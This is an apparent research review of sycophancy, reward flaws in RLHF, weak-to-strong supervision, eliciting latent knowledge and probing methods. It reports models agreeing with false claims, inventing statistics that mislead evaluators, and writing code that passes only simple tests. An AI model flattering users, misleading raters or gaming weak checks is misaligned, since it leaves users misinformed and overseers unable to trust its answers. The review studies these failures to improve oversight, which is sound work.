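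They conjecture that sharing the user's misconception matters most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, so independent raters would produce less sycophantic models. This would be useful to test, because if it holds, developers can remove part of the problem by separating the two roles. Independent raters would not help with a misconception that nearly everyone shares.

To measure how common the reward gap is, the researchers took factual questions, added a false suggestion or a challenge from the user, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies to each. Publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on prompts where corrections scored higher, as the theory predicts. Corrections had the higher average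 score on most prompts, which may help explain why optimisation had such mixed effects in the earlier study. The theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimisation, which real training lacks.

The analysis also yields a remedy, which is to subtract a penalty from the reward whenever a reply agrees with a false belief. In the invented example, a penalty of 0.5 would cancel the gap and keep agreement at its original 30%. Earlier experiments had already reduced sycophancy with such penalties. But someone has to know which beliefs are false to apply the penalty. It can therefore correct for lenient raters, but it requires a better-informed judge when raters are fooled.

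### Would simple instructions have been enough?

A 2023 forum discussion covered an experiment that altered Llama 2's sycophancy by changing its internal activity, using questions from Perez and colleagues in which users introduce themselves and their views. One commenter proposed a stricter standard for claims that human feedback is failing. They thought the evidence should show that raters miss the bad behaviour even with help from AI, and that obvious countermeasures, such as telling raters to look out for it, would not solve the problem.

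The commenter thought sycophancy on questions like these does not meet this standard, because ordinary people can easily recognise it. Developers could instruct raters to avoid it, show them a few good and bad examples, and train on prompts that tend to provoke it. The commenter expected most of the measured sycophancy to disappear then, but allowed that raters might miss subtler cases. On this view, RLHF may also increase sycophancy only indirectly. For example, a preference model might learn to favour replies that sound like a normal assistant, and normal assistants in its training text might happen to be agreeable.

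Others in the discussion disagreed about how much RLHF adds, and one cited the increases that Sharma and colleagues had measured during Claude 2's training. Later tests with Llama 2 gave some support to the prediction about removing blatant sycophancy. Fine-tuning against sycophancy made the blatant kind so rare in those tests that researchers could not measure whether a further technique helped.

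The objection is a strong argument against inferring from sycophancy that new oversight methods are generally needed. Sharma and colleagues called for methods that go beyond unaided ratings from non-experts, but their crowd workers had neither AI help nor a search engine. The hard misconceptions show that unaided non-experts are unreliable, but not whether such help would be enough. Better oversight may still be necessary, since the commenter agreed that RLHF fails where raters with AI assistance cannot identify bad answers.

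The errors were also visible in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025. According to *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026), OpenAI reversed the update after the model became so flattering that it was unreliable. The update dates from April 25th, so OpenAI took a few days at most to reverse it. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's account among reports that attribute such regressions to giving too much weight to short-term preference signals.

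People could therefore see that something was wrong, although OpenAI still released the model. Raters may have missed the problem because they judge replies one at a time. A single compliment may seem pleasant, and only someone who gets one after every message will notice the pattern. If so, the error was leniency spread over many ratings, and OpenAI could correct it because the pattern eventually became obvious. If raters had instead rewarded a false belief that everyone shared, nobody would have had a reason to complain.

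### How far developers have reduced sycophancy

If raters could have caught these errors, developers who set out to remove them should have made progress. *PARROT* (Çelebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni) compared 22 models on 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once with neutral wording and once with an added claim by a supposed expert, such as an experienced physician for medical questions, that a wrong option was correct. The follow rate, the share of questions on which the model's second answer matched the claim, ranged from 94% for a small Qwen model to 4% for GPT-5. GPT-4's rate was 80%.

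The follow rate includes questions where the model had already chosen the same wrong option without any claim. The detailed counts separate these from cases where the claim led the model to change a correct answer.

| Model | Answers matching the false claim | Same wrong answer given before the claim | Correct before the claim | Share of correct answers lost to the claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1,045 | 125 | 698 | 74% |
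| DeepSeek-chat | 573 | 74 | 386 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 140 | 44 | 73 | 6% |
| GPT-5 | 47 | 35 | 7 | 0.6% |

In the remaining matches, the model switched from a different wrong answer. GPT-5 changed only seven of its 1,201 correct answers to match the claim, so even a follow rate of 4% overstates its sycophancy on this test.

Greater knowledge explains only part of the improvement. GPT-4 answered 72% of the questions correctly when asked neutrally and GPT-4.1 answered 78%, but the follow rate fell from 80% to 10%. Something else in their training must have changed, but Çelebi and colleagues can't say what, because developers rarely publish such details. They also compared two small Qwen3.5 models before and after assistant training, and the follow rate fell by 13 percentage points in one and 27 in the other. Such training can evidently reduce sycophancy, although this comparison doesn't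 separate the effect of training on human preferences from that of other stages.

GPT-4's errors were often easy to check. It accepted 43% of the false claims about elementary mathematics, which a rater could have checked with only a calculator. GPT-5 accepted none of them. On obscure world facts, GPT-4 accepted 98% of the false claims and GPT-5 accepted 9%. Raters would find those harder to judge from memory, but they could still look them up.

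Low rates on this test do not mean that sycophancy has gone. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and the claims use fixed templates and an arbitrary wrong option rather than the most tempting one. When the researchers asked 100 harder questions without answer options, GPT-5's follow rate rose to 14% and GPT-4's was 63%. The comparison doesn't show whether the open format or the harder questions raised GPT-5's rate. GPT-5's accuracy rose from 58% to 61% when the prompt included a false claim.

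Other prompts still produce high rates in models from 2026. In the in-context updating experiments, which used especially tempting wrong options, Claude Sonnet 5 adopted the user's answer 78% of the time, a figure that includes useful corrections. The conversations in *FIGS* last several turns, so a model has more chances to give in. Developers may have removed only the forms of sycophancy that standard tests detect most easily.

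All of these tests have an answer key, so developers can see when a model has given in and train against it. The progress since GPT-4 is therefore good evidence that developers can correct errors that somebody can identify, but it doesn't show much about whether they can correct those that nobody can, since they would have no score to improve.

### Raters who looked for errors and missed them

Wen, Zhong and colleagues tested whether ordinary training makes a model's wrong answers harder to detect (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). They fine-tuned two models with 7 billion parameters and asked human evaluators to judge answers the models gave before and after RLHF. The prompts didn't include a user's opinion, and nobody instructed the models to mislead. The evaluators earned more for accurate judgments, so they had little reason to be lenient.

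In one task, the model had to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for its choice. Thirty-five people experienced in reading and question-answering, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, and they could consult the passage. The researchers trained two versions of the model. One version's reward came from earlier human judgments of such arguments, and the other's came from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare replies from different models.

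The other task was to write programs for algorithmic problems. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether each program was correct, and they could run it on their own test cases. The researchers had too few human judgments to train a reward model for this task, so they imitated how people check code. Evaluators in a pilot study had relied mostly on a few simple tests, and the reward was therefore 1 if a program passed the two simplest tests in the dataset and 0 otherwise. A program counted as truly correct only if it passed all the tests (34 on average).

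RLHF hardly made the answers more correct in any of the three cases, but human evaluators approved of them more often. The false-positive rate in the table is the share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted as correct, counting only questions the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Training reward | Rise in human approval (percentage points) | False positives before RLHF | False positives after RLHF | All evaluation errors, before and after |
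|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier judgments of arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Two simplest program tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

Someone guessing between two options would be wrong about half the time. In the first case, evaluators who read the model's argument were wrong more often than that.

Wen and colleagues checked some simpler explanations. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the case, made more errors after the model was trained, so a few gullible evaluators did not cause the effect. People also kept trying, using the full three minutes on the passages and spending slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original. When the researchers trained models on true correctness instead, the answers improved and the wrong ones misled people far less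 often. The damage therefore came from flaws in the reward, and reinforcement learning alone does not explain it.

By the forum commenter's standard, this is much better evidence than sycophancy. The evaluators were looking for errors, had a financial reason to find them, and still missed more of them after RLHF. But they had no AI assistance, so the study meets only part of the standard. The researchers also acknowledge that they did not vary the evaluators' ability and asked only whether each answer was right or wrong. Evaluators might be harder to mislead if they gave more detailed feedback.

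The time limits are the main reason to think people could have caught these errors. Groups of three to five people working without a limit produced the correct answers to the passage questions, so careful readers could find them. A developer with more money could buy more careful ratings, but many do not, and Wen and colleagues point out that public feedback often comes from anonymous users who spend about a minute on a comparison. The experiment recreates that situation well, but it only imitates the vault, where even unlimited time would not help raters.

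### Selection without a model of the rater

The title of the study by Wen and colleagues suggests that the models learned something about people. Reinforcement learning can also produce misleading answers through selection alone. A model writes many arguments, and those that happen to include a precise figure or a quotation earn higher rewards, so training makes these features more common. The model becomes more persuasive without representing what readers believe or why they would be convinced. The sycophantic replies in the misconceptions experiment are a simpler example of selection, because the researchers kept the best of 4,096 attempts without training the model further.

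The changes in the answers to the passage questions fit this explanation. Both the original and the trained models invented evidence, but the trained models' evidence looked relevant. In one case the model supported a wrong answer about open-access publishing with fabricated statistics, and the evaluator cited them as a reason to agree. The original model sometimes switched from defending one option to defending the other, while the trained models argued more consistently. Consistency and plausible figures make almost any argument more persuasive, so a model can learn to produce them without knowledge of the particular reader.

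Incorrect programs from the trained model could pass all three to five tests that an evaluator had written, although training had never included those tests. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full test set. The original model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% but often failed the evaluator's first test. Wen and colleagues suggest that the trained model may have learned to predict the tests people write. But training on easy inputs would produce such programs without any prediction about people, because people's tests resemble the simple ones used in the reward, and a program that handles easy inputs will pass many of both.

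The trained model's programs were also harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more tangled logic, so evaluators relied more heavily on their tests. This loss of clarity is more likely a side effect of optimising for two simple tests than a strategy for hiding mistakes. The reward for programming was automatic and no one read the programs during that training, so confusing a reader could not have increased the reward.

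A model of the raters would produce the same results, so none of this rules one out. To distinguish that explanation from selection, researchers could adapt the test suggested for the literal-minded film reviewer. They would reward a model for exploiting some consequences of its raters' misconception, then check whether it exploits the others too. Selection would mostly reinforce the features that had already been rewarded, so exploiting the others would suggest a model of the raters.

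It is also unclear whether the models had any internal sign that their answers were wrong. They were small and the tasks were difficult, so they may have been mistaken, and a mistaken argument can mislead a reader as well as a deceptive one. Wen and colleagues tried to detect the wrong programs from the model's internal activity, using a method that had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code. Here it did little better than guessing. The method may not transfer, or the model may have had no internal sign of the error. The experiment therefore does not establish that the model was a human simulator, which gives the wrong answer even though the right one is available inside it.

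## What changes when the model knows more than its supervisor?

A model that knows more than its supervisors can learn to give honest answers more easily. It may also understand its supervisors better, which makes human simulation easier to learn. Weak-to-strong experiments mostly recreate the first effect, so their results may be too optimistic. How much this matters depends on whether it is easier for a model to predict its raters' judgments or to express its own knowledge in their terms.

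### What a small supervisor leaves out

Burns and colleagues name two differences between their experiments and the supervision of superhuman models. They call the first imitation saliency. A student model can easily imitate its supervisor if it already has internal features that predict the supervisor's answers. Their student models were unlikely to have such features. GPT-4 had learned from text that people wrote, but it had not been trained to predict how a much smaller network would answer a science question. But a future model supervised by humans will already have had extensive practice at predicting what people write.

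Pretraining text is full of people who miss a joke and other people who point this out, so a large model probably has some representation of taking a remark literally. Relatively few labels might be enough for the model to connect that representation to the literal-minded film reviewer. A small network that misjudges reviews because of an odd combination of words has no counterpart in the pretraining text, so the large model would have to learn its errors from scratch.

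The second difference is pretraining leakage. The students had probably seen people perform the tasks during pretraining, before receiving any weak labels, since simple science questions like those in SciQ are common on the internet. If so, the labels only had to indicate which familiar task to perform. A superhuman ability might instead come from reinforcement learning or raw observation, and no text would contain examples of it. Burns and colleagues suspect that leakage helps prompting even more than it helps fine-tuning. With their largest models, five worked examples in the prompt did about as well as fine-tuning on many tasks. That result may reflect how familiar the tasks were more than how easily people could draw out unfamiliar knowledge.

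### An experiment without leaked answers

Burns and colleagues checked the second concern with images. The supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. The students used networks trained with DINO, a method for learning to represent images without labels. AlexNet labelled 40,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of images sorted into categories. The researchers left the DINO networks unchanged, trained a linear probe on top of each to reproduce AlexNet's labels, and tested the probes on another 10,000 photographs.

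| Student network | AlexNet's accuracy | Student with AlexNet's labels | Same network with correct labels | PGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 56.6% | 60.7% | 63.7% | 57.8% |
| ViT-B/8 | 56.6% | 64.2% | 74.9% | 41.5% |

Both students outperformed their supervisor, although neither had seen a category label in pretraining, so leakage cannot be the only reason that students surpass weak supervisors. The stronger student gained more accuracy (7.6 points versus 4.1) but a smaller share of what it could have gained. Two students are too few to establish a trend.

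The image experiment is still a mild test of latent knowledge. Most ImageNet categories exist because people can see the differences between them, as with dog breeds, and a network that represents images well is likely to separate many of them. Labels may be less effective at eliciting a distinction that people can't see. The DINO networks also weren't trained to predict another classifier's answers, so imitation saliency was presumably low here too. Burns and colleagues worry about a model with knowledge that never appeared in training text and a supervisor it can predict well. Neither the image experiment nor the language experiments had both conditions.

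### How well models predict people

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the open model Llama 3.1 70B on records of 160 psychology experiments, in which about 60,000 participants had made more than 10 million choices. They added trainable weights equal to 0.15% of the model's size and went through the data once. They then tested the resulting model, also called Centaur, on participants whose choices they had held out.

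The measure was negative log-likelihood, which is lower when a model gives a higher probability to what the person did. Centaur scored 0.44 and the original Llama 0.58, which correspond to giving the person's choice a probability of roughly 64% and 56%. The models that psychologists had designed for the individual experiments averaged 0.56, so Llama nearly matched them without any special training. This supports the idea that language models already have features for predicting people, and that a little training on human choices makes those features more useful.

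Predicting a rater's factual mistakes is a different task, though. In many of the experiments, participants made choices such as which of two slot machines to play, and the models could see their earlier choices. Binz and colleagues also tested the models on logic problems based on a law-school admission test, after excluding all studies of logical reasoning from the training data. Centaur again did better than Llama, but their scores of 1.65 and 1.92 correspond to probabilities of only about 19% and 15% for the answer the person gave.

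Psychologists have objected to the larger claim that Centaur is a step towards a unified theory of the mind. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), Centaur's creators treat its success at replicating behaviour as a sign that it resembles human cognition. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur models behaviour but not cognition, because it proposes no mechanism. A human simulator would need only the right predictions, whatever mechanism produced them. But it has to predict the mistakes its raters would make on questions they never labelled, and a model that has merely fitted people's behaviour may fail on unfamiliar tasks.

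*SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) asked 45 models, without giving them any special training, to predict how groups of people had answered questions from 20 datasets, which included moral dilemmas, opinion surveys and factual problems. A model scores 0 if it does no better than assuming an even split between the options, and 100 if it matches people's answers exactly. For example, if 80% of people chose one of two options and a model predicts 62%, it scores about 40, because 62% is 40% of the way from 50% to 80%.

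The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8, and most scored below 20. Within model families, scores rose roughly in proportion to the logarithm of model size. Across models, scores had a correlation of 0.94 with results on the MMLU-Pro exam, so in this generation, models that knew more also tended to predict people better. Instruction tuning improved predictions on questions where people largely agreed and worsened them where people were divided. A misconception that nearly all raters share belongs to the first group, where assistants predict people best.

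Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, found a weaker link between a model's capability and how well it predicts what students find difficult. They gave more than 20 models exam questions with the correct answers, asked how difficult students would find each question, and compared the models' rankings with difficulty data from real test-takers. The rank correlation averaged 0.28 across the models and was only 0.13 for medical licensing questions. GPT-5 scored 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1's 0.44. The models also had trouble suppressing their knowledge when asked to play a weak student.

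This is only limited reassurance, even though a model that can't tell where people struggle should have trouble reproducing their mistakes. The models may have known more about where students struggle than their first answers showed. When Li and colleagues averaged each model's predictions with those it made while playing a weak, an average and a strong student, GPT-5's correlation rose to 0.47. The models also had no examples of what this population of students got wrong, whereas a model in training receives thousands of labels from its raters. And a question's difficulty is a poor substitute for the mistakes people make on it, because it reflects how many people fail and not which wrong answer they give.

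Together, the measurements suggest that current models predict people moderately well, do better after training on people's choices, and do worst when people reason incorrectly. Imitation saliency is a real concern, but these models are far from simulating a rater as accurately as the vault example assumes.

### A clearer view of the truth

More capable models may also be easier to supervise. A model needs an accurate picture of the world to perform well, and most labels are correct, so the truth usually explains them better than any other simple pattern. Training on weak labels may even make the truth easier to extract from the model's internal activity. Burns and colleagues used correct answers to train linear probes on the internal activity of pretrained models, and the probes averaged 72% accuracy on a selection of language tasks. When they fine-tuned the models on weak labels before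 training the probes, accuracy rose to 78%. Fine-tuning on correct answers instead raised it to 82%.

However, even if a model has a clear internal picture of the world, its answers may not reflect it. The students that could copy their supervisor's answer from the prompt had the same knowledge as other students but hardly used it. Optimists therefore need to explain why training would make a model base its answers on what it believes about the world rather than on what it believes about the rater.

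One possible change is that answering as the rater would takes more work than answering honestly. The model has to work out what the rater would notice, what they would infer from it and where they would go wrong, while an honest model can just report what it has already worked out. If training favors simple or fast solutions, it should then favor honesty.

### When simulation is cheaper than translation

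Christiano and colleagues examined this argument in their 2021 report and found situations where it fails. They assume that the human simulator and the direct translator fit the training data equally well, so a penalty on complexity or computation determines which one training produces.

The translator seems simpler than the simulator, because the simulator must contain an entire model of how people reason, while the translator only needs a rule for finding each human concept in the predictor. But as the predictor grows, the translator's rules may get longer, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size. Suppose the question is how many people are in a room. If the predictor represents solid objects, the rule is short. If it represents molecules, atoms or quantum fields, the rule has to pass through more and more layers to reach people, and at some point it may become longer than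 a description of human reasoning. Training a separate reporter for a single question means the translator needs fewer rules, but it does not remove the problem.

Computation time follows a similar pattern, in that looking something up in a predictor with 10 trillion variables could be slow, which favours the simulator. The difference is that the translator can reuse the large amount of inference the predictor has already done, while the simulator has to do its own inference in the human model. This saving may grow as the predictor does. It only helps if the training questions are hard enough, because a simulator can reproduce easy human reasoning with little computation. Harder questions don't always help either, since neither reporter could decode an encrypted message, for example. Christiano and colleagues leave open whether a dataset could be designed to make translation reliably faster.

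They also considered penalising a reporter for using results from late in the predictor's computation. The translator could answer as soon as the predictor had computed that a robber takes the diamond, whereas the simulator would normally need the predicted footage, which comes later. Their counterexample is a robber who first makes the camera show the diamond permanently and only later decides whether to steal it. Once he has tampered with the camera, a viewer is certain to believe the diamond is safe, but whether it is safe is still undecided, so the simulator can answer before the translator.

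| Situation | Policy that is probably cheaper |
|---|---|
| The model's concepts resemble human ones | Translation |
| The model's concepts are many steps removed from human ones | Simulation |
| Training questions require hard inferences that the model has already made | Translation |
| People's reasoning about the training questions is easy to reproduce | Simulation |
| What people will believe is settled before the facts are | Simulation |

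The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* reports that the centre received 197 proposals when it invited others to solve the problem. Several of the counterexamples to these proposals depend on simulation being much simpler and faster than translation, which may not be true of real networks. For one family of proposals, which compress the predictor's state, the centre expects the best compression in practice to involve something like translation in some places and imitation in others. A real model might likewise report honestly on some subjects and simulate its raters on others, so good results on one subject would not show that it is honest on the rest.

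Both simulation and translation are easier with a language model. The vault's predictor learned to predict footage, so its reporter might have to build a model of human reasoning from nothing. A language model has already built a partial one in pretraining, which makes simulation easier (imitation saliency). It has also learned which human words go with many of the things it represents, which makes translation easier (pretraining leakage). Both effects apply to subjects that people write about. When a model gains knowledge in some other way, the help with translation may disappear while the help with simulation remains. If so, experiments on ordinary language tasks cover the subjects where a model is most likely to be honest.

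Label errors can also reverse an advantage in simplicity. Complexity can be measured as the length in bits of the shortest description that reproduces every label. Suppose the translator alone takes 1,000 fewer bits than the simulator, but 0.5% of the labels contain a mistake that the simulator predicts. The translator then needs a list of exceptions to match those labels, and if the list takes more than 1,000 bits, the simulator is simpler overall.

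| Number of labels | Mistakes among them | Bits needed to list the exceptions | Shorter description overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 50 | About 450 | Translator |
| 100,000 | 500 | About 4,500 | Simulator |

Real training doesn't minimise description length exactly, and it may leave some labels unmatched. But the example shows why more supervision of the same quality can make results worse when the supervisor's mistakes are systematic. Burns and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a student trained only to match weak labels, with unlimited data, should imitate its supervisor perfectly.

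### Two trends that seem to conflict

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' errors in the 2023 experiments, but Perez and colleagues had found that larger models agreed more with their users. If these trends continued up to superhuman models, the first would be a reason for optimism and the second for pessimism.

The trends are compatible because one concerns human users and the other concerns a small network acting as supervisor. A larger model may be better at predicting people without being better at predicting a small network. It would then match more of its users' opinions and still fail to pick up the small network's quirks. If this explanation is right, the number of copied errors might stop falling, or start to rise, once people replace the small network as supervisors. Burns and colleagues suggest checking whether results stay similar when, for instance, people with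 a third-grade education supervise the strongest models.

A large capability gap between student and supervisor is harmful on some tasks and harmless or even helpful on others. With the supervisor held fixed, PGR rose with student size on language tasks but fell on chess puzzles. Burns and colleagues improved the chess results by crossing the gap in stages. A small model supervised a slightly larger one, which then supervised the next, with two intermediate sizes before the largest student. In preliminary tests, the same approach brought only small gains on language tasks and none in reward modelling. We can't predict from these results what would happen on a task beyond human ability.

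The sycophancy trend is even less stable. OpenAI's base models did not show it, and in the *PARROT* comparison GPT-4.1 accepted far fewer false claims than GPT-4. A line through the scores of successive models would mix the effects of size and training. Sycophancy can also fall without models getting worse at predicting people, because developers may have trained them not to act on predictions they can still make.

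A more useful experiment would measure both abilities in the same models. Researchers could collect human labels and small-model labels of equal accuracy, test how well each student predicts the wrong labels before training, and count how many it copies afterwards. If students copied more human errors than small-model errors, and the gap was larger in models better at predicting human errors, the case for imitation saliency would be much stronger.

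### Doing a task and checking it

Critics of the comparison with the human simulator often point out that present models are not broadly superhuman. Models do exceed people at some tasks, but the human simulator problem arises only when nobody involved in training can tell a right answer from a wrong one. On the exams that Li and colleagues studied, models easily answered many of the questions that people struggle with, but every question had a known answer, so a developer could have corrected any mistake.

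If a mathematician states a theorem in a formal language, a program can check every step of a proposed proof, even one that no person could have found. If a developer rewards only proofs that pass, the model has no human judgment of the proof to imitate. But people still have to judge whether the formal statement expresses the theorem they had in mind. They also have to judge proofs written in ordinary prose, where a convincing argument may hide a gap. Progress in formal mathematics is therefore weak evidence about what models learn when no such check exists.

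Developers could also train only on problems that people can check and hope that the behaviour carries over to harder ones. Burns and colleagues tried this by fine-tuning models on correctly labelled chess puzzles that people find easy, then testing them on puzzles rated 2000 or more. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they had trained on, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse. Preliminary results on language tasks were more encouraging, although GPT-4 had estimated the difficulty of those questions and tended to rate longer ones as harder. Since the labels contained no mistakes, imitation of errors cannot explain the poor chess results. Supervision can also fall short by failing to get a model to use its abilities on hard problems.

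Persuasion poses the opposite problem to formal mathematics because the model's skill acts directly on the person judging it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with nearly 7,000 listeners and several recent models. In the first, listeners rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text chat with a person or an AI system. The AI systems moved opinions 4.6 percentage points further than elite competitive debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, researched them for about eight hours and could win cash prizes. In a later experiment, listeners could donate part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, an AI system raised donations by an average of 21 pence, and professional fundraisers raised them by 7 pence.

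The AI systems were superhuman at influencing judgments, but they do not seem to have understood the listener better. They wrote about 294 words per message almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 words in a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited an AI system to human length and speed, its advantage over debaters who had received extra coaching disappeared. The limit also reduced the number of checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across the conditions of the first two experiments, the number of checkable claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. A model could learn to make more claims through selection alone.

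Listeners judged accuracy poorly, which is the most important finding for supervision. The share of false claims in a conversation barely correlated with whether listeners felt their partner had lied or made things up (0.05). False claims were also as closely associated as true ones with a feeling of having learned a lot. If raters judge replies as these listeners did, models could earn approval for false claims as easily as for true ones. Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted listeners again five to ten months later, but a rater submits a judgment within minutes, and the label stays in the training data.

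The listeners were survey participants who were not told to check anything, and a fact-checker could assess the claims they heard. A developer could have someone verify each claim separately, or limit the model's answers to a length that a rater can follow. These measures would deal with a model that overwhelms its raters with information, but they would not help with a claim that no fact-checker could assess.

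## Do methods for extracting a model's knowledge mistake a person's belief for the truth?

These methods often mistake a person's belief for the truth when the prompt states that belief. Methods that use no labels find whichever feature stands out most in a model's internal activity, and a stated opinion can stand out more than the truth. Probes trained on questions with known answers are less prone to this error, though some of them track other misleading features. There is much less evidence about beliefs that the prompt doesn't mention.

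Researchers look inside models because labels become unreliable on hard questions. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if evaluators make learnable mistakes during training, every robustly capable model will give the answers those evaluators would judge correct. A method that never uses the evaluators' labels can't pick up mistakes from those labels. But if a person's beliefs are easier to find inside a model than the truth is, the features behind sycophancy could also mislead the tools meant to check the model's answers.

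### Searching for truth without labels

The best-known method is contrast-consistent search (CCS), from Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. (Burns also led the weak-to-strong experiments a year later.) It trains a linear probe as follows:

1. Write each question twice, once with each answer: "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One of the two must be true.
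2. Run the model on both versions and record its internal activity as a list of numbers.
3. Subtract the average of all the "Yes" lists from each "Yes" list, and do the same for "No". Without this normalisation, the clearest difference between the versions would be the last word.
4. Train the probe to turn each list into a probability *p* that the text is true, by minimising this loss over all questions:

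loss = [*p*(yes) − (1 − *p*(no))]² + min{*p*(yes), *p*(no)}²

The first term penalises inconsistency, since the probabilities of a statement and its negation should add up to 1. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5, so the second term penalises a lack of confidence. If *p*(yes) is 0.9 and *p*(no) is 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. If both are 0.5, the loss is 0.25. To answer the question, the method averages *p*(yes) and 1 − *p*(no), which gives 0.85 in the first case, so the answer is yes.

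The loss is the same if the probe swaps true and false on every question. Burns and colleagues chose whichever labeling was more accurate on the test questions, so their evaluation used a little information from the correct answers.

Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct answers. Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions at the start of the prompt. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS's accuracy on the same model rose from 82.1% to 83.8%, so the model's activity still distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

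### Why any consistent feature will do

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that every yes-or-no feature of a question can be consistent in this way, although the hope was that few besides truth would be. Let *h* be any rule that assigns each question a 1 or a 0, and take a probe with *p*(yes) = *h* and *p*(no) = 1 − *h*. The consistency term is then [*h* − *h*]² = 0, and the confidence term is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

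For example, many people wrongly believe that Sydney is the capital of Australia. If the question is "Is Sydney the capital of Australia?", followed by the irrelevant word "Banana", four probes would score as follows.

| What the probe tracks | *p*(yes) | *p*(no) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The truth | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| The common misconception | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the question ends in "Banana" | 1 | 0 | 0 |
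| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The theorem does not determine which of the first three probes training will find. That depends on inductive bias, as it does for the two reporters in the vault. Stricter logical tests might exclude the banana probe, but Farquhar and colleagues expect such tests not to exclude a probe that tracks a person's beliefs, because someone who believes a statement usually rejects its negation.

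### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues tested what CCS finds in practice by adding distracting features to film reviews that the methods had to sort into positive and negative. Their main results come from Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters. They also tested principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the activity varies most. With PCA, we can define a "prominent" feature fairly exactly as one that accounts for much of the variation between the paired versions.

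When each prompt ended in either "Banana" or "Shed" at random, accuracy on the reviews fell to chance, and the PCA probe identified the added word instead. In another test, the prompt described Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, then gave her a randomly chosen opinion of the review. Both CCS and PCA recovered her opinion instead of the review's sentiment. An instruction-tuned model showed an equally clear effect only when the prompt repeated the opinion emphatically.

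The probes may have detected matching words rather than Alice's opinion, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. Each prompt ended with "I think it is positive" or "I think it is negative", so a probe could succeed by detecting whether the last word matched the one in Alice's sentence. Sycophancy tests with stated beliefs have the same weakness.

A better test for implied beliefs used a prompt in which Alice sorted texts by topic. She sorted them correctly, except for texts about companies, which she always got wrong because she disliked capitalism. The prompt then gave a new text that Alice had not yet classified. Of 50 CCS probes trained from different random starting points, almost half predicted Alice's wrong answer on texts about companies. PCA mostly found the correct topic. So a probe can recover an answer that nobody has stated, although this prompt did describe the rule behind it.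 Alice also gave wrong answers on purpose, which is different from holding a false belief.

### A professor, punctuation and tense

Canavan and colleagues tested more methods in 2026, mostly on less artificial material. They used maths problems from the GSM8K dataset, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, which has no assistant training, had to judge whether the first solution was more correct than the second, so guessing would be right half the time. The researchers then picked one of the two solutions at random and made it stand out.

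| What made one solution stand out | Effect on the accuracy of most methods |
|---|---|
| The prompt says a professor gave the same answer | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra exclamation marks, question marks and full stops | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense instead of present | Stayed within 2 points |

The methods included CCS, PCA and several kinds of prompting. In one kind of prompting, the model labelled some examples, then relabelled them over several rounds, with its own previous labels shown in each new prompt. Another method trained a probe on an easy task with known answers (judging which of two numbers is larger) in the hope that the probe would also work on the maths problems.

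Canavan and colleagues suggest that the professor's opinion did more damage than punctuation or tense because it is more prominent to the model. But the opinion, unlike an exclamation mark, is also evidence about whether a solution is right. Professors usually get school maths right, and the model can't tell from a single prompt that this one is right only half the time. A probe that tracks the professor's opinion may be detecting his belief instead of the truth, or it may be correctly detecting the model's own judgment after the professor's opinion changed it. The second explanation would fit the finding that credible sources can shift models more than users do.

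A finding in *Not One Belief* (2026) makes the second explanation plausible. The study trained a truth probe on a model's first answer in a conversation, then applied the same probe without retraining after the user had replied. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's reading moved with the answer that the model kept. So what a truth probe measures can change during a conversation.

In another experiment, Canavan and colleagues asked about political claims from a fact-checking website without attributing an opinion to anyone. When the prompt asked whether a claim was left-wing, every method tracked political leaning. When the prompt asked whether the claim was factually correct, all but one family of methods still tracked political leaning more closely than correctness. Similarly, when the prompt asked whether an online comment was sexually explicit, most methods labelled toxicity at least as well as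 sexual explicitness.

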